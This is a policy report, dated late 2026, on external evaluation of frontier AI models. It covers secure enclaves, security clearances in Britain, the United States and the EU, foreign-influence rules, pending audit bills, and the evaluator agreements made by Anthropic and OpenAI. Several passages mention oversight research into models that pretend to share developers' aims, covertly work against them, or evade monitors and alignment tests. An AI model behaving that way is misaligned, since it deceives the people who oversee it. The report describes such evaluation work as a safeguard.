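Better technology could reduce how much developers and evaluators have to trust each other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like developers, have secrets. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side requires some information that the other wants to keep private.

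An evaluator may want to inspect a model's internal activity, which the developer guards because it could help someone reconstruct the model. The developer wants to know what the evaluator is doing with the model, but the evaluator does not want to reveal its questions, because the developer could train the next model on them. Questions about cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues cite the ARC-AGI reasoning test, whose organizers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles because they would have had to send the fully private set through OpenAI's servers.

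A secure enclave is one possible answer. It is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner look inside. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may report.
2. The enclave produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, and both sides check that it is the one they agreed on.
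3. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The evaluator can test the model without holding its weights or showing the developer the questions. The signed record can also help with another concern Bucknall and colleagues raise, that a developer might quietly test one version of a model and release another. If the record includes a fingerprint of the model file, the evaluator can compare it with that of the released version, provided the developer lets the evaluator check both.

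These tools are not ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues note that they need to become more efficient, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. A determined attacker may also be able to infer secrets from clues such as a chip's timing or power use. A narrow list of permitted outputs hinders exploratory work, in which a researcher notices something odd and wants to examine it another way.

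An enclave cannot replace a facility clearance. If an agency supplies classified questions, the computer needs government approval for classified work, however good its encryption. The people who write the questions or read the detailed results also need clearances. An uncleared evaluator might write the scoring program and receive a single unclassified score, if the agency agrees to release it. The evaluator would learn more this way than by handing over its test, but would struggle to explain the score to anyone.

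### Britain's facility security clearance

Britain's closest equivalent is the facility security clearance, which people in the industry still often call List X, its old name. It is narrower than the American clearance. A contractor needs it to hold material classified Secret or above at its own site, or material from a foreign partner classified Confidential or above. If an evaluator's staff work with classified material only on government premises, they will usually need individual vetting, but the evaluator may not need a facility security clearance.

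An organization cannot apply for a clearance on its own initiative in Britain either. It needs a sponsor, normally the government body that awards the contract or a cleared contractor that wants to subcontract part of its work. The authorities then examine the site's physical security, its computer systems and the people responsible for them. The organization names a board member responsible for security and a security controller who manages it day to day, both of whom should normally be British nationals.

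The authorities also examine foreign ownership, control and influence, including parent companies and the nationality of directors. They can ask for safeguards that keep a foreign parent away from classified work, and the contractor must report later changes in ownership or control. A British charity funded mostly by American foundations would have to explain those ties, much as an American charity has to explain ties to Britain.

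Britain vets individuals more flexibly than the United States does. Security Check, the level for regular access to Secret material, normally requires about five years' residence in Britain. It is open to foreign nationals, although some posts are reserved for British citizens. A German researcher who has lived in London for eight years might therefore qualify for work in Britain that the United States would reserve for its own citizens. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers government contractors as well as officials, so an evaluator that published protected results without permission could face prosecution.

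### Recognition across borders

A British evaluator does not need an American facility clearance to receive American classified information. Under security agreements between the two governments, the first of which dates from 1961, each can vouch for its own contractors. A classified test that an American agency wants a British evaluator to join would normally involve these steps:

1. The agency establishes that the United States may release the particular information to Britain.
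2. American security officials ask their British counterparts whether the evaluator and its staff hold the right clearances.
3. The British authorities confirm the clearances, or start the process if the evaluator does not have them yet.
4. The two governments approve the way the material will travel and any visits by staff.
5. The evaluator protects the material under British rules and cannot pass it to a third country without American consent.

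Recognition spares the evaluator a second investigation but gives it no general right of access. Much intelligence is restricted to Americans, and nuclear weapons information is shared under a separate treaty. An American agency could also decide that finding a domestic evaluator is easier.

The agreements also work in the other direction. If Britain's AI Security Institute wanted an American nonprofit to study a British Secret report, it could ask the American authorities to confirm the nonprofit's clearance. A nonprofit without a clearance could not use the agreement, because the authorities would have nothing to confirm. But the request could support an application for one, because a foreign government's need for access is a legitimate reason for an American clearance.

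### Apollo Research's position

Apollo Research is no longer the British nonprofit it is often thought to be. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had legally housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, an American form of for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It now has an office in San Francisco, and Apollo Research's *We're hiring* lists most of its staff as based in London or San Francisco.

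Apollo has therefore moved closer to the kind of organization the American rules were written for. A company formed under a US state's law and located in San Francisco could meet the conditions on legal form and location. But unlike METR, Apollo now has shareholders, so DCSA would look at who owns it as well as who funds it. Apollo says the venture firm 50Y led its first funding round, which also included several other funds and individuals. Apollo would have to find out whether any foreign person owns 5 percent or more of the company, and check the citizenship of its senior officers.

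The company has reserved the third seat on its board, and a future sixth, for "mission directors" who are independent of Apollo and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. These seats could limit investors' influence, but their holders would not necessarily meet DCSA's stricter test for outside directors.

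An American clearance would not cover the London office. Apollo would need a British sponsor, and probably a British subsidiary, to do classified work there. British officials would regard that subsidiary as foreign-owned because its parent is American. Apollo's announcement does not mention a clearance in either country. The simplest way for Apollo to take part in classified testing may be to lend a few people to the British or American government, since both have institutes that test models and Apollo has staff near them.

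### EU contracts on AI evaluation

The European Union classifies its own information at four levels, from Restricted to Top Secret. A contractor normally needs a facility security clearance for the second level, EU Confidential, and above. The clearance comes from the security authority of the member state where the contractor is registered, so a Berlin evaluator would deal with German officials even if the European Commission awarded the contract. Contractors from outside the EU can take part only if their country has a suitable security agreement with the EU. The United States and Britain both have agreements with the EU on exchanging classified information, but a particular contract may still exclude their organizations.

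Foreign control can matter even when a contract involves nothing classified. Under the Digital Europe Programme, which funds much of the EU's work on AI, the Commission can limit a call for security reasons to organizations established in and controlled from the EU. Applicants then have to declare who can exercise decisive influence over them. A Paris charity whose board is chosen by a London charity could fail that test even if all its staff were French. Not every contract has such a limit, as METR's work for the European AI Office shows.

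Most evaluation under the EU's AI Act should not require a clearance. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf, under a duty of confidentiality. The accompanying voluntary code of practice commits signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues report. The code does not specify how much access is sufficient or how a company should screen the people who receive it, so an evaluator in Brussels has to negotiate both with each developer.

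## Screening of evaluators that hold no clearance

An evaluator that never sees classified information may still have to answer questions about its funding. Some federal agencies ask about foreign influence before they pay for unclassified work. The drafters of AI audit bills, and the AI companies that give outside evaluators access, worry more about ties to the AI industry. A funder may raise only one of these concerns, as would a German foundation that owns no AI shares (foreign influence) or a Californian whose wealth comes from Anthropic stock (industry ties).

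### Defense contracts above $5 million

Congress extended foreign-influence checks to unclassified defense work in Section 847 of the defense authorization law for fiscal 2020. The section requires companies with Defense Department contracts or subcontracts worth more than $5 million to disclose their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control them), state whether they are under FOCI, and report later changes. Contracts for commercial products and services are exempt unless a senior official decides that a particular contract endangers national security or sensitive data.

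A charity normally has no beneficial owners, but it would still have to answer the question about FOCI. The section refers to companies, and a nonprofit corporation should assume it counts as one. It is less certain whether the section covers grants. Congress told the department to apply it to research and development whatever form the agreement takes, so a large research grant may require the same disclosure.

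If the Pentagon offers an evaluator $6 million to test unclassified office chatbots, the evaluator needs no facility clearance, and nobody has to investigate its executive director. But if a foreign government institute has the right to approve the evaluator's research plans, the evaluator may have to disclose that right and agree to remove it. An evaluator that sells the same tests to banks and hospitals could argue that they are a commercial service and therefore exempt. A $400,000 subcontract would fall below the threshold for these requirements.

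The law has been slow to take effect because the duty does not bind contractors until the department writes it into their contracts. The department instructed its own officials in May 2024 but was still working on the contract clause in 2025. An evaluator offered a large defense contract should look for the clause and ask the contracting officer how it applies to an organization without owners.

### Civilian grants

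The Agriculture Department has gone further than most civilian agencies. At the end of 2025, it added a foreign-influence certification to its general terms for financial assistance, according to *USDA Pioneers FOCI Limits for Non-Defense Agencies*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The certification comes with the grant, so it applies to nonprofits as well as companies. The alert mentions no minimum amount.

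Grant recipients certify that they have no agreements with, and provide no benefits to, anyone under FOCI by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another foreign adversary. An evaluator might want one of these grants to test whether AI models help people spread crop diseases. Its British and German donors would not be a problem, since neither country is an adversary, but its research contacts are a larger risk.

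The certification covers "any form of benefit (material or non-material)" provided through funded or unfunded work. ArentFox Schiff notes that this leaves recipients unsure whether academic collaborations and conference talks count. An evaluator that finds a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model and privately warns the developer might be providing a benefit, even though a warning is the responsible thing to do.

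The department also borrowed the definition of FOCI from the clearance rules, which count a foreign interest's power over an organization only if it could endanger classified information or classified contracts. Agriculture grants rarely involve either, so a recipient that a Chinese interest controls in practice might truthfully certify that it is not under FOCI. The department is very unlikely to have intended this, and a recipient would be unwise to rely on it.

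It is also unclear whether the certification covers the recipient's own foreign influence or only that of its partners. ArentFox Schiff suggests that recipients use the SF 328 to review their own foreign ties, although the department does not require the form. Recipients generally cannot see who owns or influences their subcontractors, so the firm expects recipients to make subcontractors sign the same certification. The firm also doubts the certification's legal basis, because the secretary's memorandum cites no statute and the department did not seek public comment. Until someone successfully challenges the certification, a recipient that signs it falsely risks liability for false claims.

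The Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration, which funds regional development, hosts a copy of the SF 328 on its website. Some applicants may not have to file the form, so a nonprofit would need to check the notice for its particular grant. If the notice asks for the form, the nonprofit would answer the same questions as a clearance applicant, but its answers would affect only the grant.

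### Licenses under the FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal on AI audits is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organization, a body federally licensed to assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The organization would report at least every six months and cover models that the developer uses only internally.

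A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licenses. An applicant would have to:

- report its funding sources and how it earns revenue
- audit its own staff and leaders for independence from the AI industry
- satisfy the Under Secretary that it is independent of that industry
- submit its proposed methods, its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of its assessors

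The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if a material change compromised the organization's independence from the industry.

None of these conditions concerns foreign ties. The licensing provisions, in sections 3 and 5, set no rule on the nationality of donors, directors or staff, and they do not require a clearance. The applicant does not have to be an American organization, so as the bill is written, a London charity with a Canadian chief executive could apply.

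Even without a specific rule, the government could still ask evaluators about foreign influence. The bill lets the Under Secretary make any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system, which could include a foreign-influence test. Applicants would also disclose their foreign donors in their funding reports to the department that in June ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models.

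#### Payment and independence

The developer chooses the verification organization and would presumably pay it. The bill does not explain how an evaluator that depends on fees from AI companies can show its independence from the industry. It leaves that to the regulations, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write.

The bill is more specific about a second kind of review, an annual audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. METR is stricter and refuses all payment from AI companies.

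A small nonprofit could avoid applying for a license by working as a subcontractor to a licensed organization. It would still have to follow the rules on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and technical qualifications for its part of the work.

#### Security and publication

The developer's security measures would serve some of the purposes that a clearance serves elsewhere. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, a developer could forbid note-taking and copying during the annual audit or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

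A developer's measures toward a licensed verification organization must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill does not list national security as a ground for these measures. A developer might therefore have a weaker case for withholding certain files from a foreign researcher at a licensed organization than from one at an ordinary auditor, unless export law required the restriction. The drafters may not have intended this difference.

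A license also would not make anyone eligible for classified information. The bill gives verification organizations access to "unredacted materials", but its licensing provisions do not replace the clearance rules. If a developer adapted a model under a classified contract, an uncleared organization would have to leave that work out and describe the gap in its report.

Its other findings would reach the public in edited form. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days and explain what it had removed and why. Federal officials could read the full version and ask for a review of redactions that seemed too broad. Much less would become public after a classified test.

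#### Status in December 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

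That timetable now looks unlikely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the leading Democrat on the bill, was rewriting it. She might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, so she may have a better chance next year. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

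### Other bills and state laws

A June draft bill from the House Science Committee, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), could matter more to an evaluator seeking classified work. It would establish CAISI in statute and slightly change its name. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with "covered entities" for classified and unclassified tests of advanced models.

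The draft defines a covered entity as one with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate these systems, so a nonprofit evaluator could qualify in its own right. CAISI's announced agreements, by contrast, are with developers. An agreement might help the evaluator show a sponsor that the government needs it. The draft sets no foreign-influence or clearance condition for covered entities, but the ordinary clearance rules would still apply to the classified part.

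The draft defines "foreign adversary", but not for the purpose of screening evaluators. CAISI would assess models from adversary countries, and it could not share information or exchange staff with those countries' AI institutes, though it could do both with Britain's. Information that a developer or evaluator gave CAISI would stay out of public records, and CAISI could publish it only with consent.

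Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department program that would include classified testing. The bill mainly covers what developers must hand over. A nonprofit that helped with the classified tests would presumably go through the department's usual clearance process.

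California's legislature has considered SB 813, under which the state would approve private bodies to verify the safety of AI systems, based partly on their independence from the AI industry. It has also considered AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency before carrying out certain audits. Illinois has a frontier-safety law, SB 315. No state can grant access to federal classified information, so approval in California or Illinois would not help an evaluator get into a classified test.

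| Measure | Main effect | Foreign ties and clearances | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licenses organizations that assess the largest developers | No condition in the licensing provisions; applicants must disclose all funding | In the House; Trahan was rewriting it on December 1, 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISI's voluntary testing into law | No condition on evaluators; ordinary rules apply to classified tests | Committee draft of June 2026; none of the Science Committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September |
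| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Creates an Energy Department testing program | The department's clearance rules would apply to classified tests | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| California SB 813 | Creates state-approved verification bodies | State approval would not replace a clearance | Introduced in 2025; lapsed with the session on November 30, 2026, unless enacted |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors | Enrollment would not replace a clearance | Introduced in 2025; lapsed on the same date unless enacted |
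| Illinois SB 315 | Sets safety duties for frontier developers | Compliance would not replace a clearance | Law |

Congress could still displace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act would limit state regulation, including rules on outside audits and independent verification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois' SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws those limits target. Lau and colleagues write that under Trahan's revision, federal law would override only less strict state laws. An evaluator may then have to satisfy both a federal licensing office and a state with tougher rules.

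### The White House accord

While these bills are pending, AI companies decide for themselves which evaluators to admit. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in late September 2026, major developers promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report.

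Under the voluntary accord, each company judges which evaluators count as independent. A company could choose a nonprofit, an accounting firm or a defense contractor, and it could refuse an evaluator because of a foreign donor without having to justify the decision to anyone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The contracts that followed are the best evidence of what the promises mean in practice.

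### Anthropic's terms

In October Anthropic gave a team from METR access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the company's criteria for evaluators. An evaluator should understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It should also not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

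NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report on these terms.
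- At the second, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
- The third adds access like an employee's, with similar rights to publish. METR has this level.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic guards against leaks partly by keeping the work on its own equipment.

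Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material, so readers would at least know that the two disagree. These terms seem to have required some negotiation. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks later said that Anthropic had become more open.

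The company's approval does not remove the evaluator's duties under export law. A foreign METR researcher could raise the same deemed-export question as a foreign employee of the company, so the company has a practical reason to ask about the citizenship of embedded team members even if its contract with METR does not mention citizenship.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The scheme has protocols for on-site security, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, disputes and publication. The four have different jobs:

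| Assessor | Work | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, followed by a test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
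| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of the project. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord.

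Apollo Research has disclosed the most about its terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold data merely because it might look bad.

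OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not solely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Interviews with staff are more restricted. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a safety monitor was off for a week, but the logs did not show it and OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions.

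This rule protects the company from rumor, but it also lets it keep its employees' most damaging accounts out of a report. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which should concern any evaluator who depends on interviews, whatever the reason for the firings.

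In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. The comparison with Anthropic supports him, since METR has broad access to Anthropic's internal systems, while each assessor at OpenAI gets what its project needs. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

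Some evaluators disagree with the companies about financial ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, is an existing business partner, and Anthropic is paying it. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

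### Congress and foreign money in nonprofits

In February 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, held a hearing on foreign influence in American nonprofits. It focused mainly on foreign money behind political advocacy, especially money linked to China, rather than on AI. AI evaluators are unlikely to be the first target, but a general rule requiring charities to report foreign donations would cover them too.

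A public charity reports its large donors to the tax authorities but can keep their names from the public. Its annual return does not total gifts by donor nationality. Members of Congress have proposed making tax-exempt groups report how much they receive from foreign sources. A congressional committee approved such a bill in 2024, but it did not become law. The current Congress's proposals will lapse in January unless it passes them first.

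Such a report would be easy to complete for an evaluator that had already prepared an SF 328, but an evaluator that had never asked its donors about their citizenship would first have to do so.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act already applies to evaluators without clearances. Under the Act, a group that tries to influence American policy at a foreign government's request may have to register with the Justice Department. Purely academic or scientific work is exempt, so a contract to advise the European AI Office on test methods should not require registration. If the office asked the evaluator to lobby Congress for European rules, the evaluator would need legal advice about whether to register.

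### The dispute over METR's independence

The criticism of METR in September 2026 was mostly about its ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. None of the criticism she reports concerns foreign money.

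The specific complaints were about personal and employment ties. One lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

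The reply about funding answers a charge that companies pay for METR's conclusions well, but it does not address family or career ties, which can affect judgment without any payment. The date of Christiano's appointment helps, but an evaluator could do more by barring people with close ties to a company from investigating it and by publishing that rule. If METR excluded everyone who has ever worked at a frontier company, it would lose some of the people who know best where to look.

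The complaints need different evidence:

| Concern | Who might check it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign donors could influence the evaluator | DCSA, or an agency giving a grant | Grant terms, donors' citizenship, share of income |
| AI companies or their investors fund it | A licensing office under the FRONTIER Act | Amounts by donor, and donors' holdings in AI companies |
| Its staff have personal or career ties to AI companies | The company, or a licensing office | Conflict disclosures and rules on who works on what |
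| Its donors and staff belong to the same movement | Nobody, under these bills and rules | A wider range of donors and published methods |

One donor can fall into several rows. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also led an early investment round in Anthropic. A foreign-influence reviewer would ask about his citizenship and any rights attached to his gifts. A licensing officer under the FRONTIER Act would be more interested in his Anthropic shares. Selling those shares would end the officer's interest but not the reviewer's, while becoming an American citizen would do the reverse.

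## Judging which evaluators are eligible

An evaluator can predict fairly well whether it would qualify for classified access by answering five questions in order. The last question is about foreign donors. Many evaluators will have their answer before they reach it, usually because their work is not classified or no agency has asked for their help.

### Five questions in order

1. Is the access classified? If not, the evaluator needs a contract with the AI company and perhaps an export license, and the remaining questions do not matter.
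2. Will anyone sponsor the evaluator? An agency, or a cleared contractor with classified work to share, has to state that the evaluator must see the material.
3. Is the evaluator organized under US law and located in the United States? If not, it has to go through its own government or set up an American organization.
4. Can US citizens who are able to get clearances fill the key posts? These are normally the chief executive, the board chair and the security officials.
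5. Can the evaluator reduce its foreign ties to a level that the government accepts? This depends mostly on what its funders, owners and directors have the power to do.

Asking the questions in this order saves money, because an evaluator can answer the first three with a few phone calls, while replacing a chief executive or renegotiating a grant can take months. A charity that starts by examining its donors may give up a useful foreign grant to seek a clearance that nobody was going to sponsor.

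Good answers to all five questions do not guarantee an evaluator a clearance, and the agencies responsible for nuclear weapons and intelligence information can still refuse it access to their material.

### Five kinds of evaluator

A US nonprofit with only US donors has little to explain about its funding, once it has checked who controls those donors. If it fails to get a facility clearance, the most likely reason is that it has no sponsor or that its chief executive is not a US citizen.

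A US nonprofit with foreign grants faces the same obstacles and probably a longer review. It should normally pass if its funders have no say over staff, research plans or publications, though DCSA might still object to a funder such as a Chinese state university.

A nonprofit based abroad needs a clearance from its own government, and that government needs a security agreement with the United States. Without such an agreement, the nonprofit has almost no way to qualify.

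An established research institute such as RAND already has its clearance and needs only an agency that wants the work done. It may lack some of the skills, though. In the Canary project, for example, RAND left tests of autonomous behavior to METR. An institute that depends on defense agencies for income could also find it awkward to criticize a system that one of them is buying.

DCSA would look at a commercial firm's shareholders as well as its contracts. Vals AI, a startup that tests models on industry-specific tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August (CNBC, 2026). Like Apollo Research, it would have to check its investors for foreign ownership if it wanted a clearance.

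Commercial firms can also work with the government on unclassified tests. Scale AI announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to develop voluntary tests for AI companies. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. An American shareholder is no obstacle to a clearance, but anyone who wants evaluators to be independent of AI companies would object to Meta's stake.

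The table assumes that the developer or agency wants the evaluator's help.

| Evaluator | Unclassified company secrets | Secret test material | Nuclear weapons or intelligence information | Export-controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nonprofit, US donors | Yes | Yes, with a sponsor and cleared leaders | Possible, with higher clearances and the responsible agency's consent | Foreign staff may need a license |
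| US nonprofit, foreign grants | Yes | Yes, if DCSA also accepts the grant terms | Possible, but its funders will face closer scrutiny | Foreign staff may need a license |
| Nonprofit based abroad | Yes | Only through its own government | Very unlikely | The whole team may need a license |
| Cleared US research institute | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its clearance and staff cover the subject | Foreign staff may need a license |
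| Commercial firm | Yes | Yes, with a sponsor; a foreign-owned firm also needs a formal agreement | Possible; some foreign-owned firms need extra approval | Foreign staff may need a license |

### What is public about who holds a clearance

There seems to be no public list of cleared organizations, and holders are not allowed to promote their clearances, so job advertisements are often the best public evidence that an organization has one.

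Evidence of a facility clearance is clearest for large organizations such as RAND, MITRE and Accenture's American government business, which has advertised for someone to manage its facility clearances. METR and Apollo Research have published a lot about their security and structure without mentioning a facility clearance. That is only weak evidence that they have none, because a cleared evaluator would have reason not to disclose it. An agency that needs a definite answer can ask the evaluator and check with DCSA.

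### Accenture and Faculty

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, has far stronger foreign ties than any of the nonprofits. Anthropic chose Accenture in September 2026, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

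Accenture's parent company, Accenture plc, is an Irish company with its head office in Dublin, according to Accenture's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the American securities regulator. Faculty is based in Britain. Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty on March 16, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer, according to Accenture (2026). Neither an Irish parent nor a British business can hold an American facility clearance.

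Accenture works for the federal government through a separate American company, Accenture Federal Services. Accenture's *Annual Report* for 2015 lists it as a wholly owned subsidiary of Accenture LLP, another company in the group. Accenture Federal Services has more than 13,000 staff and its own board.

The best public account of how Accenture Federal Services stays cleared is its June job advertisement, *Corporate Facility Security Officer* (2026). The officer will ensure the company complies with its "approved FOCI mitigation agreement" and will lead a team of about 20 people who handle facility security and foreign influence. Candidates must be US citizens with a Top Secret clearance and access to intelligence information, and must hold or be able to get the Energy Department's Q clearance.

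The advertisement does not name the type of agreement. Because a foreign group owns the whole company, it would normally be a special security agreement, a proxy agreement or a voting trust. The high clearances required for the post are consistent with all three.

Accenture Federal Services also limits its dealings with its parent, Accenture. Its *Standards of Federal Business Ethics and Conduct* (2024) refers staff to separate policies on visits, sharing information with Accenture and reducing foreign influence. In 2021 the company added Stephanie O'Sullivan, formerly the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to its board. Foreign-influence agreements often require directors with that kind of background, but the announcement does not link her seat to one.

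None of this gives Faculty a clearance. If an agency hired Accenture Federal Services to test a model against classified material, the cleared staff could not share the results with Faculty's researchers in London. Faculty would have to take part through the British government, like any other British evaluator.

Faculty's work at Anthropic does not require a clearance, because it concerns a company's secrets. Export controls are a greater risk. In June, Commerce barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. If that order had still been in force in September, it would have shut out any British members of Faculty's team.

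Federal rules also restrict contractors from taking conflicting roles that might bias their judgment, as Accenture Federal Services reminds its staff. Besides paying Accenture for the evaluation, Anthropic runs a joint business group with it under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. An agency that wanted Accenture Federal Services to test an Anthropic model would have to consider whether those ties created a conflict.

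#### A small nonprofit in comparison

Suppose a nonprofit with 40 staff gets 10 percent of its income from three European foundations that have no say in how it operates. Its foreign ties are much weaker than those of Accenture Federal Services, so its remedy could be much simpler. It might need only a board resolution and some American money set aside for the classified project, with no outside directors or separate subsidiary.

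The nonprofit would still probably find a clearance harder to get. Accenture Federal Services already works for many agencies that can sponsor it, while the nonprofit has to find its first. The fixed costs are also much larger relative to the size of a small group. The contractor's security team of 20 is about one person for every 650 employees, whereas if the nonprofit needed just one full-time security officer, that would be one person in 40.

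The nonprofit does better than Accenture on independence from AI companies. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers had signed the open letter on embedded evaluators' independence by September 18. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to break the letter's rule against other significant business. The nonprofit would easily meet that rule, but that would not help it in a foreign-influence review.

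### Whether refusing company money makes clearance harder

One argument is that refusing money from AI companies makes a clearance harder to get, because evaluators then depend on philanthropists, some of whom are foreign. If so, evaluators that accept the companies' money would have an advantage in classified work. METR is the obvious test case because it refuses that money. Tom's Guide reported that METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid.

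#### Is philanthropy the only alternative?

Philanthropy is the main alternative for now, but other funding sources exist. The researchers' letter is less strict than METR's policy. The researchers oppose payment that depends on the findings, but not all fees, so an evaluator could charge a developer a fixed price and still meet their condition.

Anthropic says that in the long term, funding for evaluation should come from "pooled or government sources". Pooled funding could weaken the link between an evaluator and any one company. Federal funding would help even more with a clearance, because the funding agency could also sponsor the clearance if the work was classified.

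State law may create another source of income for evaluators. CNBC reports that California's governor recently signed two bills, one setting up a framework for independent verification organizations and the other a registry of AI auditors. These appear to be SB 813 and AB 1405. If developers start to hire approved verifiers, more evaluators could support themselves with fees, but they would then depend financially on the industry.

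#### How much of the money is foreign?

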